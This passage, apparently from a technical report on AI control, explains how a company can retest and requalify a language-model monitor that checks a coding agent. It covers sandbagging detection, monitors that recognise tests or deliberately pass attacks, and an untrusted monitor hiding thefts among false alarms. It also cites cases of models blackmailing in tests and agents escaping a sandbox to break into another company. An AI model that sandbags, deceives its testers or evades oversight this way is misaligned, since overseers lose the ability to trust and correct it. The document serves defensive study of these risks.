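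Testers can also check whether more elicitation effort still raises the monitor's score. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives a pretrained model, and training thousands or tens of thousands can recover 95%. The share recovered follows an S-shaped curve as more parameters are trained. *g* should be large if the monitor's score is still rising when the testers run out of time, but it can be smaller if the score has levelled off, at least for the kind of method they used.

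*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 result from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which changing the elicitation affected performance on some tasks much more than changing the model version. An allowance based only on the usual gap between model versions would therefore be too small.

This depends on a good record of what the original testers did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for explaining its elicitation effort and suggested adding details such as how much compute it used for fine-tuning. Without such details, nobody can tell whether a new method goes beyond the old tests. Users of a closed model often can't fine-tune it or edit its activations, so they need a larger allowance.

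### Withheld, never prompted for, or newly taught

When a new method raises the score, the company needs to know why the old tests didn't show the ability. Those tests may not have asked for it in the right way, or the monitor may have been withholding it. It's also possible that the monitor never had the ability and the testers taught it to the copy.

Teaching is the easiest of these to recognise because it usually takes much more data. *Bits That Count* measures how much generalisable information a model takes in during training, and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. If four examples raise the monitor's score by 15 points, it almost certainly had the ability already, but if the same gain takes 5,000 examples, the testers probably taught it the ability.

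*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* gives a good example of ability that nobody had elicited. Fine-tuning on only 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 greatly improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. This is mildly reassuring for small monitors, although newer small models may have more ability to elicit.

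This kind of ability is harder to tell from one that the monitor was withholding, since a few examples can bring out either. A score well below chance is one warning sign of withholding. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a model that scores 16% must recognise many of the right answers to avoid them. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that adding random noise to the weights makes ordinary models steadily worse, while sandbagging models often improve first. But noise failed to bring out the hidden abilities of any of the eleven models that Le and colleagues tested, so a monitor that doesn't improve could still be sandbagging.

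Testers can also ask the monitor to judge its own earlier answers. The censored models Casademunt and colleagues studied were almost as good at spotting their own false statements as an uncensored model was. If a monitor gives a theft a score of 4 and later, in a separate conversation, calls that score wrong, it may have known the score was wrong when it gave it, or it may have made an honest mistake and noticed it on a second reading.

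A large gain alone doesn't prove that a monitor was withholding anything. In the auditing game, fine-tuning on one example raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. It raised one sandbagging model's score on a hacking test by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The extra points presumably came from new skill or from ability that the password didn't unlock.

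Balesni and colleagues generally accept the argument that a model is too weak to sandbag, but not when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. The deception tests behind the incapability claim measure some of those abilities, so the argument would be circular if a company made it about its monitor.

### Which gains count

Some people would count a newly found ability only if the monitor can use it in its deployed configuration. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, excluding prompts that supply the ability. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask for a professional translation but can't include a French dictionary. If training also counted, almost any model would fail, because enough training in deception would teach it to deceive.

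Roger points out that many evaluators instead measure how capable a model could become if people gave it the best tools, prompts and training. That matters when the danger is misuse by people. The danger with a trusted monitor is what it might choose to do, so the company needs to know what it can do when it tries its hardest. The test of a deployed scaffold should cover any capability the scaffold adds.

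Others would count any rise, because they fear a model that deliberately hides its ability. A password-locked model looks weak in its deployed configuration on every test that doesn't include the password. A sandbagging monitor could look just as weak until it found some sign that a case was real. A list of the prompts the company normally uses would not reveal the hidden ability.

The two positions agree about ability that the monitor withholds. The deployed monitor can use it whenever it stops holding back, so the whole rise counts. The discovery weakens the disposition claim even more, because a monitor that hid its ability from testers has already deceived them.

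The main disagreement is over ability that nobody had prompted for. In that case, the company should ask who could supply what was missing. The monitor reads text written by the coding agent, which could include helpful examples or an explanation of the monitor's situation, so gains from examples in the prompt should count. The agent normally can't write the opening words of the monitor's answer or edit its activations. Gains that appear only with those methods show that the ability exists, but not that anything in deployment would bring it out.

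The company often won't know whether the monitor was withholding the ability. When it doesn't know, it should count the whole rise, because wrongly trusting a deceptive monitor could do far more damage than the money and work lost by wrongly dropping a harmless one. The exception is when there is good evidence that the model was taught the ability, such as a gain that appears only after thousands of examples. Even when the company decides that a gain is out of reach, it should add the result to the configuration record, because a later prompt or tool might bring it within reach.

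### When to test an unchanged monitor again

Since no change to the monitor will prompt a retest, the company needs other triggers, most obviously the publication of a new elicitation method. The company should compare the new method with the best one its own testers used, rather than with the weakest baseline in the paper. The attention-head method scored at most 3.5 points higher on MMLU than the best older method. A company that had already tried all the older methods and had an allowance of 10 points could reasonably wait for its next scheduled test, but one that had tried only prompts should retest at once.

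A jump in a sister model's score is also a good reason to retest the monitor. A sister model is one from the same family or with the same base weights. Suppose the monitor scored 40, and another company reports that a new prompt raised a sister model from 42 to 58 on a similar deception test. The monitor may well have the same unused ability, and trying the prompt on it would take an afternoon. An unexpectedly low score can also be a warning. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing a series of models at regular steps of general capability, and looking more closely if a larger model does no better than a smaller one.

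The company should also retest at a fixed interval, because small improvements in elicitation can add up even if none would justify a retest alone. The two activation studies appeared in August 2026 and the attention-head study in November, so a yearly test would probably be too slow. Every three to six months seems reasonable for a monitor that guards anything important. Each time, the testers should run the original method as well as the new ones. If the score from the original method has also risen, the new methods can't fully explain the improvement, and the company should check whether the monitor has changed.

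## Testing the changed monitor and deciding its status

When the monitor changes, or someone finds a better way to elicit its abilities, the company has a list of claims that need new evidence. Some tests take an afternoon and others take weeks. A bad result on a quick test can make the rest unnecessary, so the company should plan the order before it starts.

### The order of work

The company should first write down which results it will accept, before anyone has seen a score from the new monitor. It should set a limit for the deception test, a margin for how far detection may fall, and the number of trials for each, and list the kinds of attack that need their own catch rate. People who have spent a month on an upgrade will find reasons to accept 26% when the limit was 25%, and by then it is hard to judge whether those reasons are good.

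The plan should also limit how often testers may repeat a test. If a monitor that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A company that tests again after a failure should therefore pool all the results.

Testers run the ability tests next, instructing the monitor to deceive them. These tests need only a few hundred short runs, and a bad result can refute the incapability claim on the first day. They also help the company interpret the disposition tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that developers can in theory measure a model's ability to evade detection and use the result to decide how much to trust tests of its alignment. The relevant abilities include noticing an evaluation and controlling what appears in the chain of thought. If the monitor has them, good behaviour in a disposition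 test is weak evidence, so there is little point in running the disposition tests first.

The detection comparison comes after both because it needs hundreds of labelled attacks. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company evaluates its internal monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past them. A smaller company may have hardly any recorded incidents and will have to rely more on simulated attacks.

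Finally, the company runs the new monitor beside the old one on live traffic for a week or two and acts only on the old one's scores. The trial can reveal problems that a labelled set would miss, such as slow answers when traffic is heavy or many alerts about a harmless job that the set left out. Engineers should read the actions on which the two monitors disagree most.

### What a run without failures shows

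Some failures are bad enough that the company wants to see none at all in testing. For example, the monitor should never pass a plain, undisguised password theft. If its true miss rate on such thefts is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* tests without a miss is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Had the true rate been any higher, the testers would have seen at least one miss more than 95% of the time. For small *p*, the expression is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is

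*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact formula requires 299 tests without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%, or 473 tests if one miss occurs.

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. If failures come at a steady average rate of one every *T* hours, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*T*). Setting this to 5% gives

*t* = *T* × ln 20 ≈ 3*T*

This is why IEC 61508 requires three million hours for its lowest safety level, where the target is one million hours between failures. EL-Sayed calculates that 99% confidence, instead of 95%, requires at least 4.6 million hours. The next safety level needs ten times as many. Three million hours is about 342 years, so a company would have to add up the hours of many copies running at once.

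However, an hour without an attack doesn't test whether the monitor catches attacks, so the hours formula is better suited to faults that can happen at any time, such as crashes and missing scores.

Both formulas also assume independent tests. If testers produce 300 attacks by rewording 30 originals ten times each, the monitor may treat all ten versions of an attack alike. In the worst case, the testers have only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence. This can happen because a perfect record is also what one would expect from tests that are all nearly the same.

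### When the monitor can tell a test from real use

Neither bound holds if the monitor can tell tests from real use, because both assume that a failure is as likely in a test as in deployment. A monitor that fails on purpose would avoid doing so in a test it recognised. Let *d* be the share of real attacks it would deliberately let through, and *r* the share of tests it recognises and therefore answers honestly. Its deliberate failure rate in the tests is then (1 − *r*)*d*, so a run of *n* tests without a failure shows only that *d* is below roughly

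3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

With *r* = 0.96, only about 12 of the 299 tests are informative. If the monitor fails none of those 12, the upper bound is 22% rather than 1%. If the monitor recognises every test, no number of tests can put a limit on *d*. The company usually doesn't know *r* either.

A figure like 96% is plausible for the newest models. 凤凰网 reports that in one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. But a model that considers the possibility hasn't necessarily concluded that it is in a test. It may also suspect a test during real work, in which case it can't tell tests from real work and *r* could be much lower.

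Models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 2025, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models during tests in which the models could act covertly. Removing signs that a model suspected a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which the models that reasoned most about how testers would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. How a model interprets the purpose of a test may explain part of this. For example, a model that interprets a warning as an artificial obstacle in a puzzle might ignore it.

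Developers still know little about how much evaluation awareness changes their own models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behaviour audits and found that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI have also disagreed about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests because they were better trained or because they noticed the evaluation. Test scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

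These are all frontier models, and an older, weaker monitor probably recognises fewer tests. The company can check by asking the monitor to sort a mixture of real and test transcripts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both a model's ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment and its propensity to do so. Ability is the safer measure for the bound, since a monitor may notice a test without mentioning it. If the monitor sorts no better than chance, even with a good prompt and some examples, the rule of three is a reasonable guide.

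Realistic tests are easier to build for a monitor than for an agent. OpenAI tests agents by replaying conversations from real use, but it has to simulate the agents' tool responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that it is a test. A monitor that only reads transcripts needs no simulated tools. Testers can take a recent real transcript, insert a few lines in which the agent steals a file, and leave the rest unchanged. This advantage largely disappears once the monitor has a search tool.

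OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the absolute rates were inaccurate. Comparing an old monitor with a new one may likewise still be useful despite some test awareness, as long as both recognise tests about equally often. If the change has made the new monitor better at spotting tests, this may account for some of its apparent improvement.

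### Training on the test

A test also loses its value when the training data look too much like it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional situations where the model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of runs. After training on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the model behaved well, the rate fell to 15%. When the model in the transcripts also gave thoughtful ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

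Training so close to the test almost eliminated misbehaviour on that test but didn't reduce it in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on situations like those in the test, and it hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

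The researchers got better results by training on conversations they wrote in which a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. With 3 million tokens of these, about a twenty-eighth as much data, the model did as well on the original test and better on an audit. Its low score on the test was also more convincing, because nothing in the training resembled the test.

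A company that fine-tunes its monitor should therefore keep its disposition tests away from whoever prepares the training data, and some of the tests should differ in kind from anything in that data. New examples from the same template aren't enough, since that is roughly what the Claude models had trained on. If a test leaks into the training data, the company should drop it from the evidence for that monitor and say so in the configuration record.

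Ability tests have the same weakness. Developers could easily train a monitor to refuse whenever testers ask it to deceive them. Its score would drop to almost zero, but it could still be just as able to deceive as before.

### How much of the old evidence carries over

The old version of the monitor may have years of use and thousands of tests behind it, and ignoring that record would be wasteful. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think one could reasonably call IEC 61508's conditions for counting past use too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to work out how much relevance it has lost.

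Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate this for the worst case. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the old system is known to fail, and *c* the assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

The formula assumes that if the assessor is wrong, the new system fails every time. If a company's old monitor misses 18% of attacks and the company is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the formula gives the new monitor a miss rate of 1 − 0.9 × 0.82, or about 26%.

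New tests quickly rule out the most extreme possibilities. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 cases and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate starts at 11%. It falls to 0.5% after the new system passes 10 tests without a failure, and to 0.104% after 1,000. But even 10,000 such tests leave it at 0.1%, the limit the assessor had set for the old system. It could fall further if the assessor had some confidence that the old system was perfect. Engineers can sometimes justify that confidence for simple safety software, but not for a language model.

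Engineers often treat the old system's record as if it were the new one's and add the new tests to it. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this shortcut is too optimistic, even if the engineers are certain that the new system is no worse. In one example, the old system is expected to fail about once in 1,000 cases, and the new one then passes 100,000 tests. The shortcut gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000, nearly three times as high.

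The reason is that the shortcut gives too little weight to the possibility that a change improved a bad system just enough to pass its tests. If the old version had been very unreliable, tests would have exposed it, but a slightly better version might pass them all and still be fairly unreliable.

A longer record for the old version doesn't always help either. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has been tested in one city and will be used in another. At first, more miles without a death in the first city reduce the number needed in the second. Beyond a certain point, the required number rises again, without limit. This happens because the assessor believes that the car is probably no worse in the second city, but assumes nothing about how it would perform there if that belief is wrong. As the record in the first city becomes more exceptional, it becomes more plausible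 that the car will do worse in the second. A spotless record for the old monitor is therefore a poor reason to test the new one less.

The company also needs a basis for *c*, and its own history of updates is a good place to start. If 3 of the last 20 updates lowered the monitor's catch rate, the company shouldn't be more than about 85% sure that the next one won't.

The best basis is a change that can't easily make things worse. In an example from Salako and colleagues, engineers add a second, independent monitor to a safety system, and this monitor can also trigger the safety action. The combined system misses only what both parts miss, so it misses nothing the old system would have caught. A company gets the same benefit if it keeps the old monitor and lets the new one raise additional alerts.

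All of this concerns failures by mistake, and the old record offers no protection if the new monitor has learned to deceive.

### Four possible outcomes

Once the results are in, the company can decide on one of four outcomes.

- **Keep.** All three claims hold within the limits the company set in advance. The new version becomes the qualified monitor, and its settings and test results go into the configuration record.
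- **Keep for narrower use.** The claims hold for some tasks or settings only. For example, the new monitor might check everything except database changes, where its catch rate fell. Ordinary software has to enforce the boundary, and the company needs another monitor or a person for whatever lies outside it.
- **Suspend and restore the old version.** The new version has failed a test, or the company can't finish testing it. The old one goes back to work, provided its own evidence still holds. If the new version was already live, the company also has to recheck the actions it passed.
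- **Treat as untrusted.** The company accepts that the monitor might fail on purpose but still finds it useful. Its alerts count, but a low score from it is never a reason to let an action through.

The last two can apply together, with the old version back in the trusted position and the new one in a lesser role.

Restoring the old version isn't always possible. If the company upgraded its monitor because a new coding agent was too hard for the old one, the old detection claim no longer holds for that agent. If a better elicitation method has raised the old version's deception score, its incapability claim is also in doubt. People may then have to do more of the checking until the company finds a monitor that passes.

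### One monitor from start to finish

Suppose the company has fine-tuned its monitor on several thousand labelled actions to stop the false alarms about nightly backups. (The numbers that follow are invented.) Before testing, the company writes down that the fine-tuned monitor may succeed in at most 25% of 400 deception trials, and that its catch rate on 500 attacks may be at most 3 percentage points below the old monitor's.

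In the first test, which measures deception, testers tell each monitor to let through thefts from one account without arousing suspicion. The old monitor succeeds in 48 trials (12%) and the new one in 124 (31%). The 95% intervals are roughly 9% to 16% and 27% to 36%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The new score is over the limit even before the company adds its allowance for ability the testers missed. A matched control, trained on the same transcripts but with a harmless question, scores 13%, which suggests that the training on attacks caused the increase.

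That ends the incapability claim, and the company could stop there. But the new monitor might still be worth having in some other role, so the company goes on to compare detection. Both monitors score the same 500 attacks, each at a threshold that produces 100 alerts a day:

| | New monitor catches | New monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old monitor catches** | 385 | 25 |
| **Old monitor misses** | 30 | 60 |

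The old monitor catches 410 attacks (82%) and the new one 415 (83%). Only the 55 attacks on which they disagree affect the difference, which is (30 − 25)/500, or +1.0 point. Its standard error is

√(30 + 25 − (30 − 25)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.0148

or 1.48 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about −1.9 to +3.9 points. The lower end is above −3, and the new monitor passes.

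The new monitor passed because both monitors were tested on the same attacks. If the company had given each monitor its own set of 500 attacks and found the same two catch rates, the interval would have run from about −3.7 to +5.7, and the new monitor would have failed. Even with pairing, 500 attacks is a fairly small set for this margin. A new monitor that was exactly as good as the old one, and disagreed with it as often as this one did, would pass only about half the time. With 1,000 attacks, it would pass about 80% of the time.

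The interval includes zero, so the company can't be sure that the new monitor catches more attacks than the old one, but any loss is probably smaller than 3 points. This is a much stronger result than finding no significant difference, which can happen in a small test even when the new monitor is far worse. With 50 attacks, 3 gains and 6 losses, the interval would also include zero, but it would run from about −18 to +6 points, so the catch rate might have fallen sharply.

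The company also checks which kinds of attack the 25 losses involve, and finds them spread across many. If 14 of them had been among the 60 thefts disguised as backups, with only 2 gains there, the catch rate for those thefts would have fallen by 20 points, and the overall difference would not have shown it. The new monitor would then have been fit only for narrower use, even with a good deception score.

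In a two-week trial alongside the old monitor, the new monitor reduces alerts about nightly backups from 40 of the 100 daily alerts to 5, which leaves 35 for other activity. It returns a score for all 140,000 transcripts, so by the rule of three, its rate of missing scores is below about 1 in 47,000. The possibility that the monitor knows it is being tested doesn't weaken this result much, because it is reading real work and a missing score is almost always an accident.

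The new monitor is at least as good a detector, within the margin, and gives the engineers far more useful alerts, but the incapability claim no longer holds. Its perfect behavior in the disposition tests now counts for less because it is better at deception. Training it until it fails the deception test would probably teach it to refuse the test and leave the ability in place. Narrower use doesn't help either, because the monitor could let a theft through in whatever area the company left to it.

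The company makes the old monitor its trusted monitor again, since its deception score of 12% is still under the limit and the other evidence for trusting it still holds. The new monitor runs beside it as an untrusted monitor, and an alert from either one holds the action. Together they catch 385 + 30 + 25 = 440 of the 500 attacks, or 88%. If the new monitor deliberately withholds alerts, the company still has the old monitor's alerts, so it is no worse off than with the old monitor alone.

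This holds only if the engineers can read the extra alerts, which may number up to 100 a day. If they still have time for only 100 a day in total, they will miss some of the old monitor's alerts because they are reading the new one's, and an untrusted monitor could hide a real theft among false alarms. The company therefore puts the old monitor's alerts in a separate queue, which the engineers read first, and limits how many alerts the new monitor can raise.

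The old monitor still flags the nightly backups, so the engineer who started this process still gets the same false alarms. The next step is to try an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, which may have learned enough about backups without becoming so good at deception. It would have to take the deception test first, under the same 25% limit.

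## Approving routine changes in advance

The engineer has now spent weeks on one change to the monitor, and many more will be needed as testers find new kinds of attack, the coding agent takes on new work, and the backups move to another machine. If the company wants to make 30 changes a year and a full set of tests takes three weeks, testing them all would take 90 weeks.

Under a rule that strict, the team would probably stop improving the monitor or keep editing it without telling anyone. Unreported edits are worse, because the configuration record would then describe a monitor that the company no longer runs. But if the company exempts every edit from testing, the original test results will eventually describe a different monitor from the one in use.

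Some updates can't wait three weeks. Anthropic (2026) still publishes plans from October 2024 that describe classifiers for screening what users ask and what its models answer. The company planned to update these classifiers regularly, and to retrain and test them quickly when someone found a new way around them.

A company can decide in advance which changes it will allow and what tests each must pass. Medical device manufacturers already do this.

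### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Devices that use AI are awkward to regulate this way because, as the National Law Review points out, AI may need repeated adjustments by design. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows a version from December 2024. It recommends three parts:

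- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose the manufacturer of a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans expects to retrain it every three months on scans from more hospitals. The plan would describe this retraining, name the test scans and set the lowest acceptable accuracy. The impact assessment might consider whether the program could get better on new scanners but worse on old ones. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application to release each retrained version that meets it.

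The plan wouldn't cover extending the program to find tumours as well. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the guidance explains when a modification still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding.

A company could write a similar plan for its monitor, but it would be approving its own plan, whereas the FDA is independent of the manufacturer, so it matters more who signs. Unlike a stroke program, a monitor could also deliberately do well in a test and then fail in use. The company therefore has to list in the plan which changes could affect the monitor's ability or willingness to deceive, and keep those out of the quick route.

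### Planned changes and new models in EU law

The EU's AI Act makes a similar allowance for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider has to carry out a conformity assessment before selling such a system, to check that it meets the law's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A monitor that checks a company's own coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the rule is mainly useful as an example.

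The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind companies build monitors from. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* summarises the European Commission's guidelines on when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties. This happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes it does when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

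If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a modifier who exceeds the threshold takes on a provider's obligations only for the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

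Computing power is a poor guide to whether a monitor needs new tests. Suppose its base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Each token costs about as much to train on in fine-tuning as it did originally, so the company would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If it trains once on 4,000 labelled transcripts of 5,000 tokens each, that is

4,000 × 5,000 = 20 million tokens

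or 250,000 times too few. Yet small fine-tunes can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. A new prompt, search tool or memory uses no training compute at all, so a compute threshold would never catch it.

The threshold also depends on who makes the change. According to Orrick, further training by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much computing power it uses. A monitor's users need new evidence whoever did the training, though the rule may be a sensible way to assign legal duties. The Commission's underlying test, whether capabilities have changed significantly, is closer to what users need.

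### What makes AI developers test again

The largest developers retest mainly when a model becomes more capable. Google DeepMind checks for meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance after post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. It repeats the full assessment only if these could also undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may run the initial check on models that aren't at the frontier, which could include the kind of small model companies use as monitors.

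Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a fixed schedule. In the July version, the company commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research.

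OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding significant features, if those changes mean the old reports no longer reasonably apply. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, and runs lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

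OpenAI's rule for modified models would be unsafe if applied to monitors. If a model is below the company's threshold for high capability, fine-tuned, distilled or quantized versions of it ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think they have become significantly more capable. This is reasonable when the worry is that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, since a little fine-tuning is unlikely to make a weak model capable of that. But a monitor could lose its trusted status after a much smaller gain, in an ability that OpenAI's capability tests weren't designed to measure.

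All three companies use monitoring as a safeguard, but none of their frameworks has a rule for requalifying a model that works as a monitor. Anthropic comes closest. When it describes a safeguard in a risk report, it promises to either keep following that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It also promises to make a strong effort to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. These promises would cover a change that weakened a monitor, but Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on evaluations of its automated offline monitoring.

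OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It had just started requiring monitoring whenever its Astra models used tools, and not only in training and evaluations, after deciding that they might have critical cyber capabilities. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was evaluating both models and safeguards at each stage of development and requiring a safety review before the next stage. These reviews are a good time to test a monitor, but the monitor's prompt might change many times between them.

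### A one-page plan for the monitor

OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a model's risks. A company can do the same for its monitor by sorting likely changes into three lists.

The plan starts from a baseline, the last version to pass a full set of tests. In the running example, the baseline catches 410 of 500 stored attacks at 100 alerts a day and succeeds in 12% of deception trials, below the limit of 25%. The lists are based on the tests recommended for each change in earlier sections.

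**Allowed after an automatic test**

- Corrected typos, new line breaks and synonyms in the prompt
- A new alarm threshold that keeps alerts between 80 and 120 a day
- Updates to the serving software that leave the weights, numerical precision and message template alone
- A faster search tool that returns identical results for stored searches within the same time limits
- Repairs to the code that sends out alerts

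**Needs partial requalification**

- Reordered rules, a new output scale or a request for quoted evidence: full detection tests
- New examples in the prompt: full detection tests and brief disposition tests
- A shorter reasoning budget: full detection tests
- A change in numerical precision: full detection tests, and a check that the ability tests used a version at least as precise
- A new coding agent, or new work for the old one: detection tests on that agent and that work, and a check of the other claims

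**Suspends trust at once**

- Any change to the weights, including a small adapter
- A new tool, a broader permission, memory between cases, or the power to block or edit
- A longer reasoning budget than the ability tests covered
- Details of the company's systems in the prompt, or an automatically optimised prompt
- An unexplained change, such as a file hash that doesn't match
- An ability score over the limit once the company adds its allowance for what testers missed

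Any change that isn't on a list suspends trust in the monitor until someone with authority has classified the change. The plan expires after six months or ten automatic approvals, whichever comes first, and the monitor then needs a full set of tests.

If the company plans a change that would suspend trust in the monitor, the old version can keep working while testers examine the new one. If the change is already live, the company takes the monitor out of service, as it would if a host had made a change without telling it.

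The automatic test reruns the stored actions and a day of ordinary traffic, then blocks the release if any result is outside the limits. It should also include recorded incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and later broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The designers already knew about this incident, so the result is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch new attacks, but a later version that missed it would clearly have become worse.

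The plan could also include regular fine-tuning, as the FDA's plans can include retraining. The company would approve the data sources, training settings, tests and limits once, then use them for every update. Each new version would still start untrusted and be tested on all three claims, but nobody would have to redesign the tests or debate the limits again. If a new attack needs a quick response, the retrained monitor can raise extra alerts from the first day while the old one keeps its trusted role.

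Suppose that 20 of the 30 yearly changes need an hour of automatic testing, eight need three working days and two need three weeks. Including two scheduled full tests, testing then takes about 17 weeks a year instead of 90.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the automatic test compares each version only with the one before it, and passes any version that catches at most five fewer of the 500 stored attacks. If ten prompt edits in a row each reduce the number caught by four, every edit passes, but the monitor's catch rate falls from 82% (410 attacks) to 74% (370 attacks).

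A comparison with the baseline would have stopped this. If the plan allows a total loss of 15 attacks, or 3 percentage points, the fourth edit fails because it brings the loss to 16. When Google DeepMind checks a model for new capabilities, it likewise compares the model with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment.

The comparison with the previous version is still necessary because it can reveal a loss that the baseline comparison hides, and show which edit to reverse. Suppose earlier edits raised the number of attacks the monitor catches from a baseline of 410 to 440, and a new edit lowers it to 400. That is only 10 below the baseline, which is within the limit, but the monitor catches 40 fewer attacks than it did before the new edit.

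Drift can also return when the company sets a new baseline. If each full requalification allows another loss of 3 points, the catch rate could fall from 82% to 79%, then to 76%, even though the monitor passes every test each time. The plan should therefore include a minimum that doesn't move with the baseline, here 395 of the 500 attacks (79%). The company can still decide to accept less, but it has to do so openly.

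Both versions have to score any new attacks added to the test set, so the company should keep the baseline in working order. The labelled attacks reserved for final tests should stay out of the automatic test too.

Small edits can add up to a change that catch rates don't reveal. Ten edits might each replace a vague phrase with a slightly more exact one, such as "another machine" with "the backup server". Each edit looks like a swap of synonyms, but together they could tell the monitor a good deal about the company's systems. The company should classify each edit by the total difference between the new prompt and the baseline prompt. Once that difference includes details of the company's systems, the company should suspend trust in the monitor, even if the latest edit changed only two words.

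### Who approves

The team that wants a change shouldn't approve it. The engineer sees every false alarm about backups, while a missed theft may go unnoticed or become another team's problem. Even a careful engineer will therefore tend to put too much weight on reducing alerts. The team that runs the coding agent has a similar conflict of interest, because the monitor slows down its work.

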